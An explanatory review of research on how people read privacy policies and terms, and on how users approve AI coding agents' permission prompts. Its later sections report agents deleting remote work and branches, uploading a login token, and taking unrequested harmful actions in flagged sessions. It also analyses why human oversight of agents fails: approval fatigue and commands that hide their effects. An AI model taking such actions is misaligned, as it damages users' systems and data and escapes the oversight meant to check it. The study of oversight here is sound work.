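Steinfeld's participants had to agree to a privacy policy of only 451 words before taking part in a survey. One group saw the policy by default. The other group, of 64 people, saw a checkbox for agreeing and a link to the policy.

*Bolder is Better* (Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler, 2021) reports that 13 people in the link group, or 20.3%, opened the policy. The group was small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 32%. The observed rate is close to the rate of about a quarter in the NameDrop experiments and far above the one or two in 1,000 among software shoppers. People who volunteer for research are probably more willing to look at what researchers show them.

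The 13 who opened the policy mostly skimmed it. People in the default group spent close to a minute on it, and they later knew more about how their data would be used.

The difference in knowledge is good evidence that showing people a short text informs them better than offering them a link, but much weaker evidence that they read it carefully. Four-fifths of the link group had never seen the policy and could only guess at its contents, so people shown the text might well have done better after only a minute of skimming.

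The people who chose to open the policy read it less closely than the people who were shown it by default, which is also odd because they presumably cared more about it. They may have wanted to check one thing and stopped once they found it. The default group may have assumed that reading was part of the task, since a researcher had put the text in front of them and was tracking their eyes. One group had only 13 people, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

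### Whether a minute is enough

Reading all of Steinfeld's policy at 250 words per minute would take 108 seconds, so someone could read 55% of it in a minute. At the speeds Brysbaert gives for most adults, they could read 39% to 67% of it in that time.

To finish in one minute, a person would have to read 451 words per minute, close to the medical students' skimming speed of 471. At four fixations a second, a person makes about 240 in a minute. At the medical students' rates, 451 words would take about 235 fixations to skim and about 500 to read properly. The students were different people reading a different kind of text, so the close match with skimming is partly luck, but the gap between 240 and 500 is too large to be explained by luck.

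The average of about a minute could result from several kinds of behaviour. Everyone may have skimmed the whole policy, or everyone may have read the first half properly and stopped, or half the group may have read every word while the other half glanced at the page for ten seconds or so. Each person's fixations on each paragraph could show which of these happened. Turner cites Steinfeld for the finding that people often look at headings and visual elements but skip blocks of dense text, which would fit skimming. But Turner also repeats the mistaken figure of 76 work days, so this summary may be unreliable too.

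It is therefore reasonable to say that the default group read "quite carefully" compared with people who mostly opened nothing, but the phrase overstates how carefully the group as a whole read the policy.

### A policy ten times as long

The policy in Steinfeld's study was less than a third as long as the median policy in 2019, and about a tenth as long as the average in Wagner's 2021 sample of mostly popular sites. If people still read 55% of the text, they would spend about ten minutes on a policy of 4,510 words. If they still spent one minute, they would read 5.5% of it.

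The NameDrop experiments nearly test this, since every participant had terms of about that length on screen. In the average time they spent, the students could have read about 5% of the text and the older adults about 7%. Neither experiment used an eye tracker, and people might have spent longer on the terms in a laboratory. But to match Steinfeld's 55%, the older adults would have had to spend about eight times as long and the students about eleven times.

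Ebert and colleagues compare Steinfeld's participants with the students who opened NameDrop's 7,977-word privacy policy, and suggest that people are more likely to read shorter texts in detail. Steinfeld's participants did read a larger share of their shorter policy, but not more words. They had time for about 250 words, while the NameDrop students, who spent slightly more than a minute on their policy, had time for about 300.

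### One policy in three layouts

A better layout might help people get more out of a policy they look at for only a minute. In *Designing for Understanding* (2026), Xiao, Wu and Jo combined the policies of TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat into one of about 2,000 words and showed it to 48 people in one of three layouts. Seventeen saw continuous text with bold headings, 15 saw only the section titles and had to click to open each section, and 16 saw the titles with a one-sentence preview under each.

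The participants were mostly students, their average age was under 21, and 41 were women. They thought they were testing the usability of a new social network, and the policy appeared after a mock sign-up.

The average dwell times were 8.0 seconds for continuous text, 5.9 for titles only and 6.2 for titles with previews. These are almost certainly averages per section, since people could barely have read two sentences of the policy in that time. Xiao and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.10 with a p-value of 0.043, which would require about 400 observations, and 48 people and nine sections give 432. Multiplied by nine, the dwell times come to about 72, 53 and 56 seconds for the whole policy, enough to read 11% to 15% of it at 250 words per minute.

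The table sets the continuous version beside the other texts that people saw without having to click.

| Text | Words | Average seconds | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinfeld's policy | 451 | about 60 | 55% |
| Xiao and colleagues' policy, continuous text | about 2,000 | about 72 | 15% |
| NameDrop's terms, students | 4,316 | 51 | 5% |
| NameDrop's terms, older adults | 4,741 | 81 | 7% |

The longest text has more than ten times as many words as the shortest, but the times people spent on the texts differ by only about half a minute. The studies had different participants and measured time differently, so small differences between their times mean little. Most visitors to the British public bodies' websites also spent about a minute on policies of very different lengths.

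The layout did affect where people looked. With continuous text, they generally went from top to bottom, and their attention often faded towards the end. Some fading is normal, since *One page of text* found that looking times fall steadily down the page even when people read thoroughly, perhaps because they go back over the earlier lines. With titles only, people skipped sections and jumped around the most, and their fixations were shorter than with continuous text, as expected from skimming. With previews, they followed a more orderly path and skipped fewer sections.

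The layouts' effect on looking time is less clear. Xiao and colleagues report that people with previews looked for significantly less time than people with titles only, even though the preview group's average was slightly longer. Both can be true, because the test compares ranks, and a few very long dwell times can raise an average. But people with titles only skipped the most sections, which should have given them the lower ranks, so the paper quite possibly reports this comparison backwards. The p-values for dwell time are probably also too small, because nine sections viewed by one person aren't nine independent observations.

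No layout clearly helped people understand the policy. Participants answered 63% of the questions correctly overall, with no significant difference between the three groups. Each group had only about 16 people, too few to reliably detect anything but a very large difference, so previews could still have a modest benefit.

There is also no way to tell how much of the 63% score came from reading, because nobody answered the questions without seeing the policy first. Most students probably already knew that social networks personalise advertisements, and 87.5% answered correctly on that topic. Only 27.1% did on two-factor authentication, a login method that requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

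People who looked longer tended to answer more questions correctly (r = 0.33). That accounts for about 11% of the variation in scores, and some of it may arise because people who care about privacy look longer and know more to begin with. Longer individual fixations went with very slightly lower scores (r = −0.10). Xiao and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that people's eyes rest longer on words they are struggling with.

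Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how they had read. The titles-only layout received the highest average satisfaction rating, 7.25, compared with 5.35 for the layout with previews and 5.12 for continuous text. It also gave participants the greatest sense of control, but they skipped the most when using it. All three groups rated their own carefulness at about 5 out of 10. A company that tested these designs by asking customers which they preferred would probably choose the one in which people skipped the most.

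### Colour, icons and headings

Colour can also affect where people look in a document. In *How do software users read software installation agreements?*, Hsieh and Hsu (2016) showed Chinese-language licence screens to students in Taiwan and had usable data from 28. On ordinary screens, 87.5% started reading at the top left. When the key terms were in red, 63.9% looked at some of those terms first, and the key passages received more fixations and viewing time than on the other screens.

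But the red text may not have made people read more of the agreement. In Hsieh and Hsu's table, the number of fixations on the whole text differed significantly between the types of screen, but the total time spent looking at it did not (p = 0.645). In their text, they write that the time did differ, so either the table or the text is wrong. If the table is right, the red words mostly redirected attention that people were already giving. That can still be useful if the red words are the important ones, but the company chooses which words to colour. Hsieh and Hsu wanted to discourage piracy, so they recommend highlighting the rules that users tend to break, which aren't necessarily the terms that could harm users.

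Turner tested icons on 20 students, who viewed a streaming service's policy before deciding whether to subscribe. Those who saw icons beside the text spent an average of 56 seconds on it and answered 83% of the memory questions correctly, compared with 48 seconds and 75% for the rest. The difference in memory is about half a question out of six, which could easily be chance with so few people.

Participants in most of these experiments knew that a camera was following their eyes, which probably made them read more carefully than they would at home. Fitzgerald (2026) tried to avoid this in *Disconsent forms*, an Irish undergraduate thesis, by telling 114 people that the study was about how they played the word game Wordle. The eye tracker actually recorded how they read the study's own information sheet and consent form.

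Participants spent an average of 47 seconds on the information sheet, and less time on each page than on the one before. Heat maps show that they looked most around the headings. Fitzgerald points out that the eye movements may show skimming instead of reading, and the study didn't test comprehension. A consent form for a word-game study also seems less risky than a contract with a company that sells data, so participants had less reason to read it closely.

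Many participants reported strong concerns about privacy, but those with stronger concerns didn't spend longer reading. Neither did those who rejected cookies on websites, although people do that to protect their privacy. Rejecting cookies usually takes a click or two rather than several minutes of reading.

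## Trials of shorter, clearer and summarised terms

Concern about privacy doesn't seem to make people read privacy policies and terms of service, so several research teams have tried to improve the documents. A redesign might get more people to open a document, help them understand it, or lead them to decide differently. Researchers need to test these outcomes separately, because a person can open a policy without understanding it, or understand it and still click "agree".

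The Behavioural Insights Team ran the most varied set of trials, six online experiments for the British government between May and July 2018. It recruited 7,953 people, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and region, and each took part in two experiments. People saw an invented company's terms or privacy policy in one of four randomly chosen formats, then answered eight multiple-choice questions. They knew the questions were coming and earned about 10p for each correct answer, so they had more reason to read than real customers do.

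### Getting people to open the document

In one experiment, people signing up with an invented shop saw three buttons, one of which led to the privacy policy. About 16% opened the policy. When the button had a "5 min read" label, about 33% did. Telling people that this was their last chance to read the policy before signing up raised the rate by about 7 percentage points. Addressing them by name and telling them that they controlled their data raised it by about 4 points, but that increase could be due to chance.

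Elshout, Elsen and colleagues (2016) had already found a similar effect in *Study on consumers' attitudes towards Terms and Conditions (T&Cs)*, written for the European Commission. In their mock online shops, showing participants a message that the terms took less than five minutes to read raised the share who opened them from 9.4% to 19.8%. Those who opened the terms after seeing the message also spent longer on them on average.

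Two separate experiments found that stating a reading time doubles the opening rate, so the effect is probably real. But a company can only promise a five-minute read if its document has at most 1,250 words, assuming a reading speed of 250 words per minute. That is half the median length in McDonald and Cranor's sample. The average policy in Wagner's 2021 sample would need a "17 min read" label, and the Behavioural Insights Team doesn't know whether such a label would put people off. Elshout and colleagues suggest making the label compulsory, which would give companies a reason to shorten their terms.

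It is less clear whether the extra people who opened the policy learned much. The group with the time label scored 14% higher on the questions than the control group, while the group told that they controlled their data scored 22% higher, even though far fewer of them had opened the policy. Scores also differed between formats among the 1,401 people who never opened it, even though the buttons contained no answers. Some of the apparent gain in understanding must therefore come from chance or from differences in who chose to open the policy.

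### Getting people to understand it

The other five experiments mainly tested understanding. The table shows how each format changed the number of correct answers compared with the control group, which averaged between 3.1 and 4.5 out of eight.

| Document | What the control group saw | Format tested | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's terms | Link | Full text in a scroll box | +26% |
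| Shop's terms | Link | Four key terms with icons | +34% |
| Shop's terms | Link | Four key terms as questions and answers | +36% |
| Price comparison site's privacy policy | Key points and link | Pop-up notes as people filled in the form | +9% |
| Price comparison site's privacy policy | Key points and link | Key points with icons | +7% |
| Price comparison site's privacy policy | Key points and link | Key points that open when clicked | No clear change (−4%) |
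| Social network's privacy policy | Full text | Icons throughout | −8% |
| Social network's privacy policy | Full text | Examples about a user called Sam | No clear change (−2%) |
| Social network's privacy policy | Full text | Boxes for opting in or out | No clear change (−5%) |
| Phone contract | Full text | Half the length | No clear change (+1%) |
| Phone contract | Full text | Half the length, with emoji | No clear change (+2%) |
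| Phone contract | Full text | Half the length, with a summary table | No clear change (+2%) |
| Room-sharing site's terms | Full text | Shorter words and sentences | No clear change (0%) |
| Room-sharing site's terms | Full text | Worked examples | No clear change (+1%) |
| Room-sharing site's terms | Full text | Slider showing cancellation fees | No clear change (−3%) |

In publicity for the trials, the Behavioural Insights Team says that simple presentation tools can increase understanding by up to 36%. That figure is the best of 15 results, a rise from 3.4 correct answers to 4.6. A person who guessed every answer about the shop's terms and never chose "don't know" would get about 2.6 right. Most of the improvement came from questions that the summaries answered directly, on which scores rose by 81%.

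The gains depended largely on what the control group saw. The control group for the shop's terms saw only a link, so any text on the page was an advantage. The price comparison site already displayed its key points, and improvements there were much smaller. When everyone saw the full document, no redesign raised the overall score. The trials therefore support putting a few important terms where people will see them, but offer little support for rewriting or decorating a long document.

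Halving the phone contract, from 1,440 words to 700, plausibly added no more than about a quarter of a correct answer to people's scores. The cut was still useful, because people learned about as much from a text that takes three minutes to read as from one that takes nearly six. Simplifying the room-sharing terms from roughly college level to the level of a 13- or 14-year-old also made no difference overall. The simpler terms raised scores by 17% among people with no qualifications beyond the exams taken at 16, but the team looked for this effect only after seeing the main results, and the effect disappeared when they included people with A-levels.

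Elshout and colleagues got somewhat better results from shortening the terms. They tested about 1,000 people in each of 12 European countries, who had to scroll through a shop's terms to finish an order. With very short and simple terms, 26.5% said they had read everything, compared with 10.5% for the long version. People shown the short version also did slightly better on a comprehension test. The rise in self-reported reading doesn't necessarily mean that people made more effort, since someone who spends a minute on every document will finish only the short ones.

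The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a guide for businesses based on its trials, helped shape a new international standard for online terms. The standards body BSI announced the standard in *International guidance aims to address confusing online terms and conditions* (2026). A company that follows such guidance only by simplifying its wording, without displaying the main terms, may not inform its customers any better.

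### Feeling informed

People were poor judges of how much they had understood. Their confidence and test scores were almost unrelated for the price comparison site (a correlation of 0.02) and only weakly related for the social network (0.12). All three shortened versions of the phone contract made people more confident that they understood it, but none clearly improved their scores.

Shorter terms also increased trust. In Elshout and colleagues' trial, people trusted the short version more than the long one and didn't feel that it left out anything relevant. They were right, because both versions had the same substance. But someone who has seen only the short version can't tell whether anything is missing, so they might have felt the same about a version that left out an important fee.

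A company may lose customers by being clear about bad news. When the price comparison site used icons to illustrate its key points, people understood more but became less interested in the service and trusted it less. One icon showed a currency symbol, which may have made it obvious that the company earned money from their data. The phone company's summary table increased trust, so a company choosing between the two designs has an obvious reason to prefer the table.

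### Software that notices skipped passages

EyeTC keeps the original wording and checks whether people look at it. Toreini and colleagues used an ordinary webcam to estimate where someone was looking. If the person accepted the terms without looking at enough of the text, the software displayed a warning and highlighted the passages they had missed.

The trial involved 62 students, who thought it was about how people choose between pictures. Afterwards, they could enter a draw for €20 if they read and accepted 914 words of terms. Everyone had to scroll to the end, then saw a warning about the importance of reading legal documents and had to return to the text. For half of the students, the text then highlighted the passages they had missed.

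| | Warning only | Warning and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | 125 seconds | 122 seconds |
| Second visit | 38 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Total | 163 seconds | 266 seconds |
| Correct answers out of 15 | 8.8 | 10.0 |

Reading the terms once at 250 words per minute would take 219 seconds (the paper gives 196). The students with highlighting spent long enough to read everything at that speed, and the others spent long enough to read about three-quarters. The students with highlighting spent 103 seconds more and gave 1.2 more correct answers on average.

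The experiment doesn't show that the eye tracking was necessary. Highlighting draws attention wherever it appears, and the webcam's estimates were so imprecise that Toreini and colleagues didn't use the gaze data in their analysis. A third group shown randomly highlighted passages would have tested whether it helps to highlight the ones a person skipped. If random highlighting worked as well, a website could get the same benefit without a camera and avoid the strong privacy concerns that both groups had about letting software track their eyes.

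### Whether people decide differently

*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) provides the best-known evidence that simpler disclosures don't change behaviour. Ben-Shahar and Chilton created an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before the questions, people saw one of several versions of a privacy notice, some of which followed expert advice on clear titles, concrete examples and plain language. The policy stated that the researchers would sell the data, give it to insurance companies and not keep it secure, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*.

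The simpler versions had little or no effect on what people understood, what they expected their rights to be or how much they revealed. People were satisfied with the policy, including those in a control group who had seen a blank screen instead. Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that such disclosures don't work, so he and his co-author on the paper circulated it before collecting the data, to reassure colleagues that they hadn't adjusted the study to fit their views.

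One version was a warning box listing the five most unexpected practices, much like the one Ayres and Schwartz proposed. According to the Behavioural Insights Team's literature review, people who saw it answered an average of 1.53 out of five questions correctly, compared with less than one for the other versions. They were about as willing to share their information as people who saw the ordinary policy.

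This is strong evidence that a clearer notice won't help people who barely look at it. It is weak evidence about what they would do if they understood the notice, because most of them evidently didn't know what would happen to their data. Even with the warning box, people got more than two-thirds of the answers wrong. The supposed medical purpose may also have reassured them, as the university's name probably did in the NameDrop experiments.

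Clearer wording can fail to change people's views even when they read it. In an experiment by Kugler and Strahilevitz, 1,441 Americans read extracts from policies on Facebook's facial recognition and Google's scanning of emails. Some saw older, vague wording and others saw an explicit description. There was evidence that they read closely, but the wording made no measurable difference to their views. Many thought they had authorised practices they found highly intrusive, even when the policy was vague. They seem to have relied on what they already believed about the companies.

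Clearer information did change decisions in some trials. The Behavioural Insights Team's review describes a 2007 laboratory experiment by Good and colleagues in which 222 people considered installing programs that contained adware. When they had only a long licence agreement, 17% cancelled the installation, compared with 56% when they saw a short summary first. When the summary appeared after installation, 62% removed the program. The review also cites a field experiment with 1,451 customers of payday lenders, in which showing customers the dollar cost of repeatedly extending a loan reduced borrowing by 11% over the next four months.

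The results may differ so much because unwanted software and loan fees are concrete harms that people learned about while they could still easily avoid them, whereas the sale of data to an unnamed company is a much vaguer harm. However, the studies also differ in many other ways.

Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) measured understanding and consent together in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*. They showed 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's learning app in one of six designs. All the parents had to scroll through the full text and then take a six-question quiz without looking back. They needed at least five correct answers to pass. Parents who also saw a recap in slides had the highest first-attempt pass rate, 41.7%, but this was not significantly higher than the rate for plain text.

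In three of the designs, parents could consent whatever their score, and 97.3% of those who had failed did so. Many of them may have known the main terms by then and found them acceptable, because the researchers had shown them the correct answers before asking for their decision. The parents were also only imagining that their child wanted to use the app.

In the other three designs, parents who failed the quiz had to review the material and try again, and they couldn't consent unless they passed. About two-thirds of those who retook the quiz improved. But the researchers had told them which answers were wrong, so some could have improved just by choosing a different option. A compulsory quiz gives a company some evidence that a customer knows the main terms, but it also turns away customers who would otherwise have clicked "agree".

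### Summaries written by language models

Language models can summarise a policy or answer questions about it in seconds, and some early studies suggest that this helps. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) describes a system that explains individual clauses and flags risks. In its developers' test, people who used it understood significantly more about data collection, sharing and retention than people without it. They were also less likely to agree to practices that conflicted with preferences they had stated beforehand. The results are encouraging because they cover decisions as well as understanding, although a statistically significant difference can still be small.

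Other studies rely more on people's impressions. *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026) tested language-model assistants in virtual reality, and some users felt they grasped the important points faster by reading a chatbot's answers. In *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025), Soneji, Panda and colleagues asked people about short descriptions of terms from "Terms of Service; Didn't Read", a project that summarises and grades websites' policies. Most said they understood the descriptions. Confidence predicted scores poorly in the British trials, so neither result shows that people had learned much.

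It is harder to establish how often a model leaves out or misstates a clause. Dewri (2025), in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, warns that models can misread policies in subtle but significant ways. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* comes closest to providing a rate. Its researchers compared a model's answers about online shops' policies with their own, and the answers matched more than 80% of the time on three of the four questions. Some of the mismatches were due to the researchers' mistakes rather than the model's. For example, they had overlooked one shop's statement of how long it kept data because it was in the introduction.

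Summarising also involves choosing what to leave out, which is harder to mark as right or wrong. *APPSI-139* (2026) compares several models' summaries of part of a policy. The researchers considered the summaries by Llama 3 and Kimi fragmented, while GPT-4o copied out almost the entire text, which avoids most omissions but saves readers little time. They preferred the summary by their own specialised model, but this was only one example. Newer general models are considerably stronger and may well do better.

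Users are unlikely to notice most errors in a summary, because they usually haven't read the policy. Linking each statement to its source clause, as *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* does, makes misstatements easier to catch, but it doesn't help users notice clauses the summary omits.

### Relying on whoever wrote the summary

A 200-word summary takes 48 seconds to read at 250 words per minute, which is about as long as people tend to spend on a policy. Reading summaries of this length for the 1,462 sites in McDonald and Cranor's estimate would take about 20 hours a year, compared with 244 for the full policies. However, readers would have to trust whoever decided what to include in the summaries.

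How much people lose when a summary leaves terms out depends on what they would have read without it. The summary table in the phone contract raised scores by 7% on the questions it answered but lowered them by 7% on the rest, presumably because some people stopped after the table. The shop's summaries didn't lower scores on the terms they left out, and people given the question-and-answer version even did slightly better on those terms. The control group had only a link to the full terms, so the summaries replaced very little reading. Most real customers also get only a link, and for them an imperfect summary is probably better than none.

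An incomplete summary can do harm if it reassures someone who would otherwise have been cautious. A company that writes its own summary can mention free returns and omit the cancellation fee without saying anything false. A consumer group has less reason to do this. There is also no obvious reason why summaries from a language model that the customer chooses would favour the seller, but if the model gets a clause in a popular policy wrong, it may give thousands of people the same wrong answer.

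People seem to consider who is vouching for the terms. Elshout and colleagues tested short endorsements that told shoppers the terms were fair without describing them. An endorsement from a consumer organisation generally increased people's trust and their willingness to buy. People also trusted this endorsement more than good ratings from other customers. A shop's own promise to be fair didn't help, and sometimes made people less willing to buy.

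## Approving the actions of AI coding agents

A consumer usually agrees to one long document. People who use AI coding agents approve much shorter texts, but they may have to do it dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused a clearly dangerous command that appeared among ordinary requests.

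### What a permission prompt looks like

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps with little human input. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and a language model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running tests. Software on the user's computer carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. A single session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*).

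The agent has the same access to the computer as the user, so its mistakes can be serious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from inside the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted work from a remote server, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

A permission prompt is a request to approve a single action. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched the file for the result.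 The user could approve the script and also tell Codex not to ask again about that kind of edit.

Agents can usually take some actions without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area where the agent could act freely, and the other 720, about one in 14, would have needed a person's approval. At that rate, a session with 700 actions would produce about 50 prompts. The rate depends heavily on the task and the settings.

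A hundred prompts of 20 words each would total 2,000 words, which would take eight minutes to read at 250 words per minute. That is shorter than the median privacy policy in McDonald and Cranor's sample. Commands are harder to read than prose, but being interrupted by each prompt to make a separate decision is a bigger difficulty than the amount of text.

### The planted command

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did no harm.

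With 1,053 people, chance alone could shift the refusal rate only within a range of about 12% to 16%. About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's explanation is approval fatigue, meaning that people who repeatedly have to approve things stop paying close attention. This is plausible, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of that command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had got through 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly.

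Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the approvals, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. The command was short, so its length can't have put them off reading it either. Some may have developed a habit of approving without reading in earlier work, like the people in Böhme and Köpsell's experiment who accepted anything that looked like a licence agreement. Others may have read the command and not cared.

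The testers had good reason not to care, because they weren't working on their own projects and deleting files from a test environment does little harm. As with the first-born and kidney clauses in the NameDrop experiments, someone who clicked "approve" may have noticed the problem and assumed that nothing bad would happen. It is also not entirely clear who the testers were. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", but the caption of its chart, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them "paid developers". Testers with little programming experience might not have recognised a dangerous command.

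The article doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary commands. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused ordinary commands at the same rate, they were hardly more likely to refuse the dangerous command late in a session, when 5% of them refused it.

Anthropic designed the test and published the result to support a product change. It was about to replace manual approval with an automated check as the default for most subscribers, and a low score for human reviewers helped its case. But even if Anthropic's conditions had halved the refusal rate, the true rate would still be only about 27%. Willison, a programmer who often writes about the security risks of coding agents, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely.

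Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, in which users had their own work at stake, that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among the sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Flagged sessions aren't typical, and a language model did the grading, so 6.3% is not an error rate for users in general. But the result suggests that users also approve harmful commands outside the laboratory.

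Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems. In March it had written that the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

### People who expect danger

Results from a browser game suggest that people can recognise dangerous commands when they are looking for them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays of the game, in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock.

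| | Anthropic's testers | Players of Wauters' game |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | One per session | About 34% of commands |
| Told to look for danger | No | Yes |
| Approved an obviously dangerous command | 86.4% | 11.7% |

The players approved about a third of all threats, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the computer. The players and Anthropic's testers differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the game how much of the gap comes from rarity and how much from the warning. The players had also chosen to play a game about computer security, and many came from a programmers' forum. But it seems unlikely that most of Anthropic's testers would have approved the command if they had been watching for it.

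Watching for threats also led players to block safe commands. They blocked a routine command for clearing out old build files 45% of the time. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Even that rate of false alarms would be hard to tolerate at work. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, a person who blocks a fifth of the safe ones wrongly stops the agent about 20 times for every real threat.

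### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and says this high rate suggests that many of them click without thinking. In March it had reported 93%. It doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a change in the kinds of action that trigger a prompt.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because nearly all the requests may deserve approval. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which judges requests in place of the user, approved 713 of the 720 requests in its snapshot (99%), a higher rate than that of Claude Code's human users. The two products differ, and the reviewer may have missed some dangerous actions, but the 99% rate alone doesn't show that it approved requests without examining them.

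Suppose one prompt in 100 is for a dangerous command. A careful user might refuse that one and two others they didn't want, while a careless user might refuse three at random. Both would approve 97% of prompts, but the careful user would catch every dangerous command and the careless user would catch about 3% of them. Anthropic's experiment is more informative than its usage data because Anthropic knew the right answer to the planted prompt.

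The 97% approval rate also excludes commands that users have set to run without a prompt. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. These users may have decided that the risk was acceptable, for example because the machine had nothing valuable on it. But they weren't reviewing individual commands, so the approval rate overstates how much human review takes place.

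### Why people reject so many plans

When Claude Code presents a plan before starting a task, users reject it 39% of the time, which is 13 times the rate for individual commands. Plans are usually longer than commands, so users reject the longer text more often.

One reason is probably that plans are rarer. A task may need one plan and dozens of commands, so reading the plan is less likely to become a reflex. Plans are also written in ordinary language, which makes anything unwelcome easier to spot.

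The biggest difference may be that a plan offers a real choice. There are usually several reasonable ways to write a piece of software, and a user who dislikes one can ask for another. Refusing a command, by contrast, mostly delays work the user has already asked for. Sauro similarly said that people skip software licences because they can't install the program if they refuse.

Anthropic takes the 39% as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That is probably true, but plans may also deserve rejection more often. A user who rejects one may only want a different file name. A fairer comparison would be to plant a harmful step in some plans and count how many people catch it.

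People can also reject plans and still follow the agent on the decisions that matter. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If each decision had two options and the agent had no influence, they would have matched it about half the time. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since such decisions often have more than one defensible answer, but the analysts were presumably deciding much less for themselves than they appeared to be.

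For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Many worked out a detailed plan with the agent first so that they would have less to check and repair later. Some then treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent did. One said they just looked at the plan, adding, "I don't care what it does in between."

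The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they did, they mostly glanced at its explanations to see whether these seemed to match its actions. They also looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as a task taking unusually long.

This saves a lot of effort, but an agent can still take a bad action under a sound plan. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work within a software project). The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. "Clean up old branches" would look harmless in a plan, and the user would see the problem only in the command.

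Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most of the tasks the developers gave to agents were small. Skipping the intermediate steps is more reasonable when an agent finishes in a few minutes than when it works for hours, and agents have taken on much longer tasks since 2025. The interviews are good evidence that experienced developers skip these steps, but not of how common this is.

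### Commands that hide their effects

The planted command in Anthropic's study was clearly dangerous, but many harmful commands aren't. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in setup.py. Even a user who reads the prompt carefully can't know what they are approving unless they also open that file and read the code.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files or of flaws that would let them do so. Uninformative approval prompts played a part in 31 of these. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Closer reading therefore wouldn't prevent all the harm. Most of the reports came from a website where programmers report bugs, so they don't show how often each problem occurs in normal use.

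Making the missing information available may not be enough. The threat that players missed most often in Wauters' game was the command `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. The game's log, directly above the prompt, showed that the command would send data to an outside address. Players missed this and two similar commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of the same general type. They were in a hurry, and many presumably never looked at the log. Stating a command's effect in the prompt itself might work better, just as British shoppers learned more from key terms on the page than from a link.

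### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem has a more basic cause than badly designed prompts. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They define oversight as monitoring, checking or overriding an AI system, or stepping in, so an overseer may approve an agent's commands or only check its results.

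The first part of the argument is that an overseer has to do their own work while keeping track of a lot of fast-moving information. Most decisions are routine, so people fall back on quick judgments and find it hard to switch to careful ones when something unusual comes up. The second part is that, over months or years, people who leave the work to agents get less practice and gradually lose the skill they need to recognise mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

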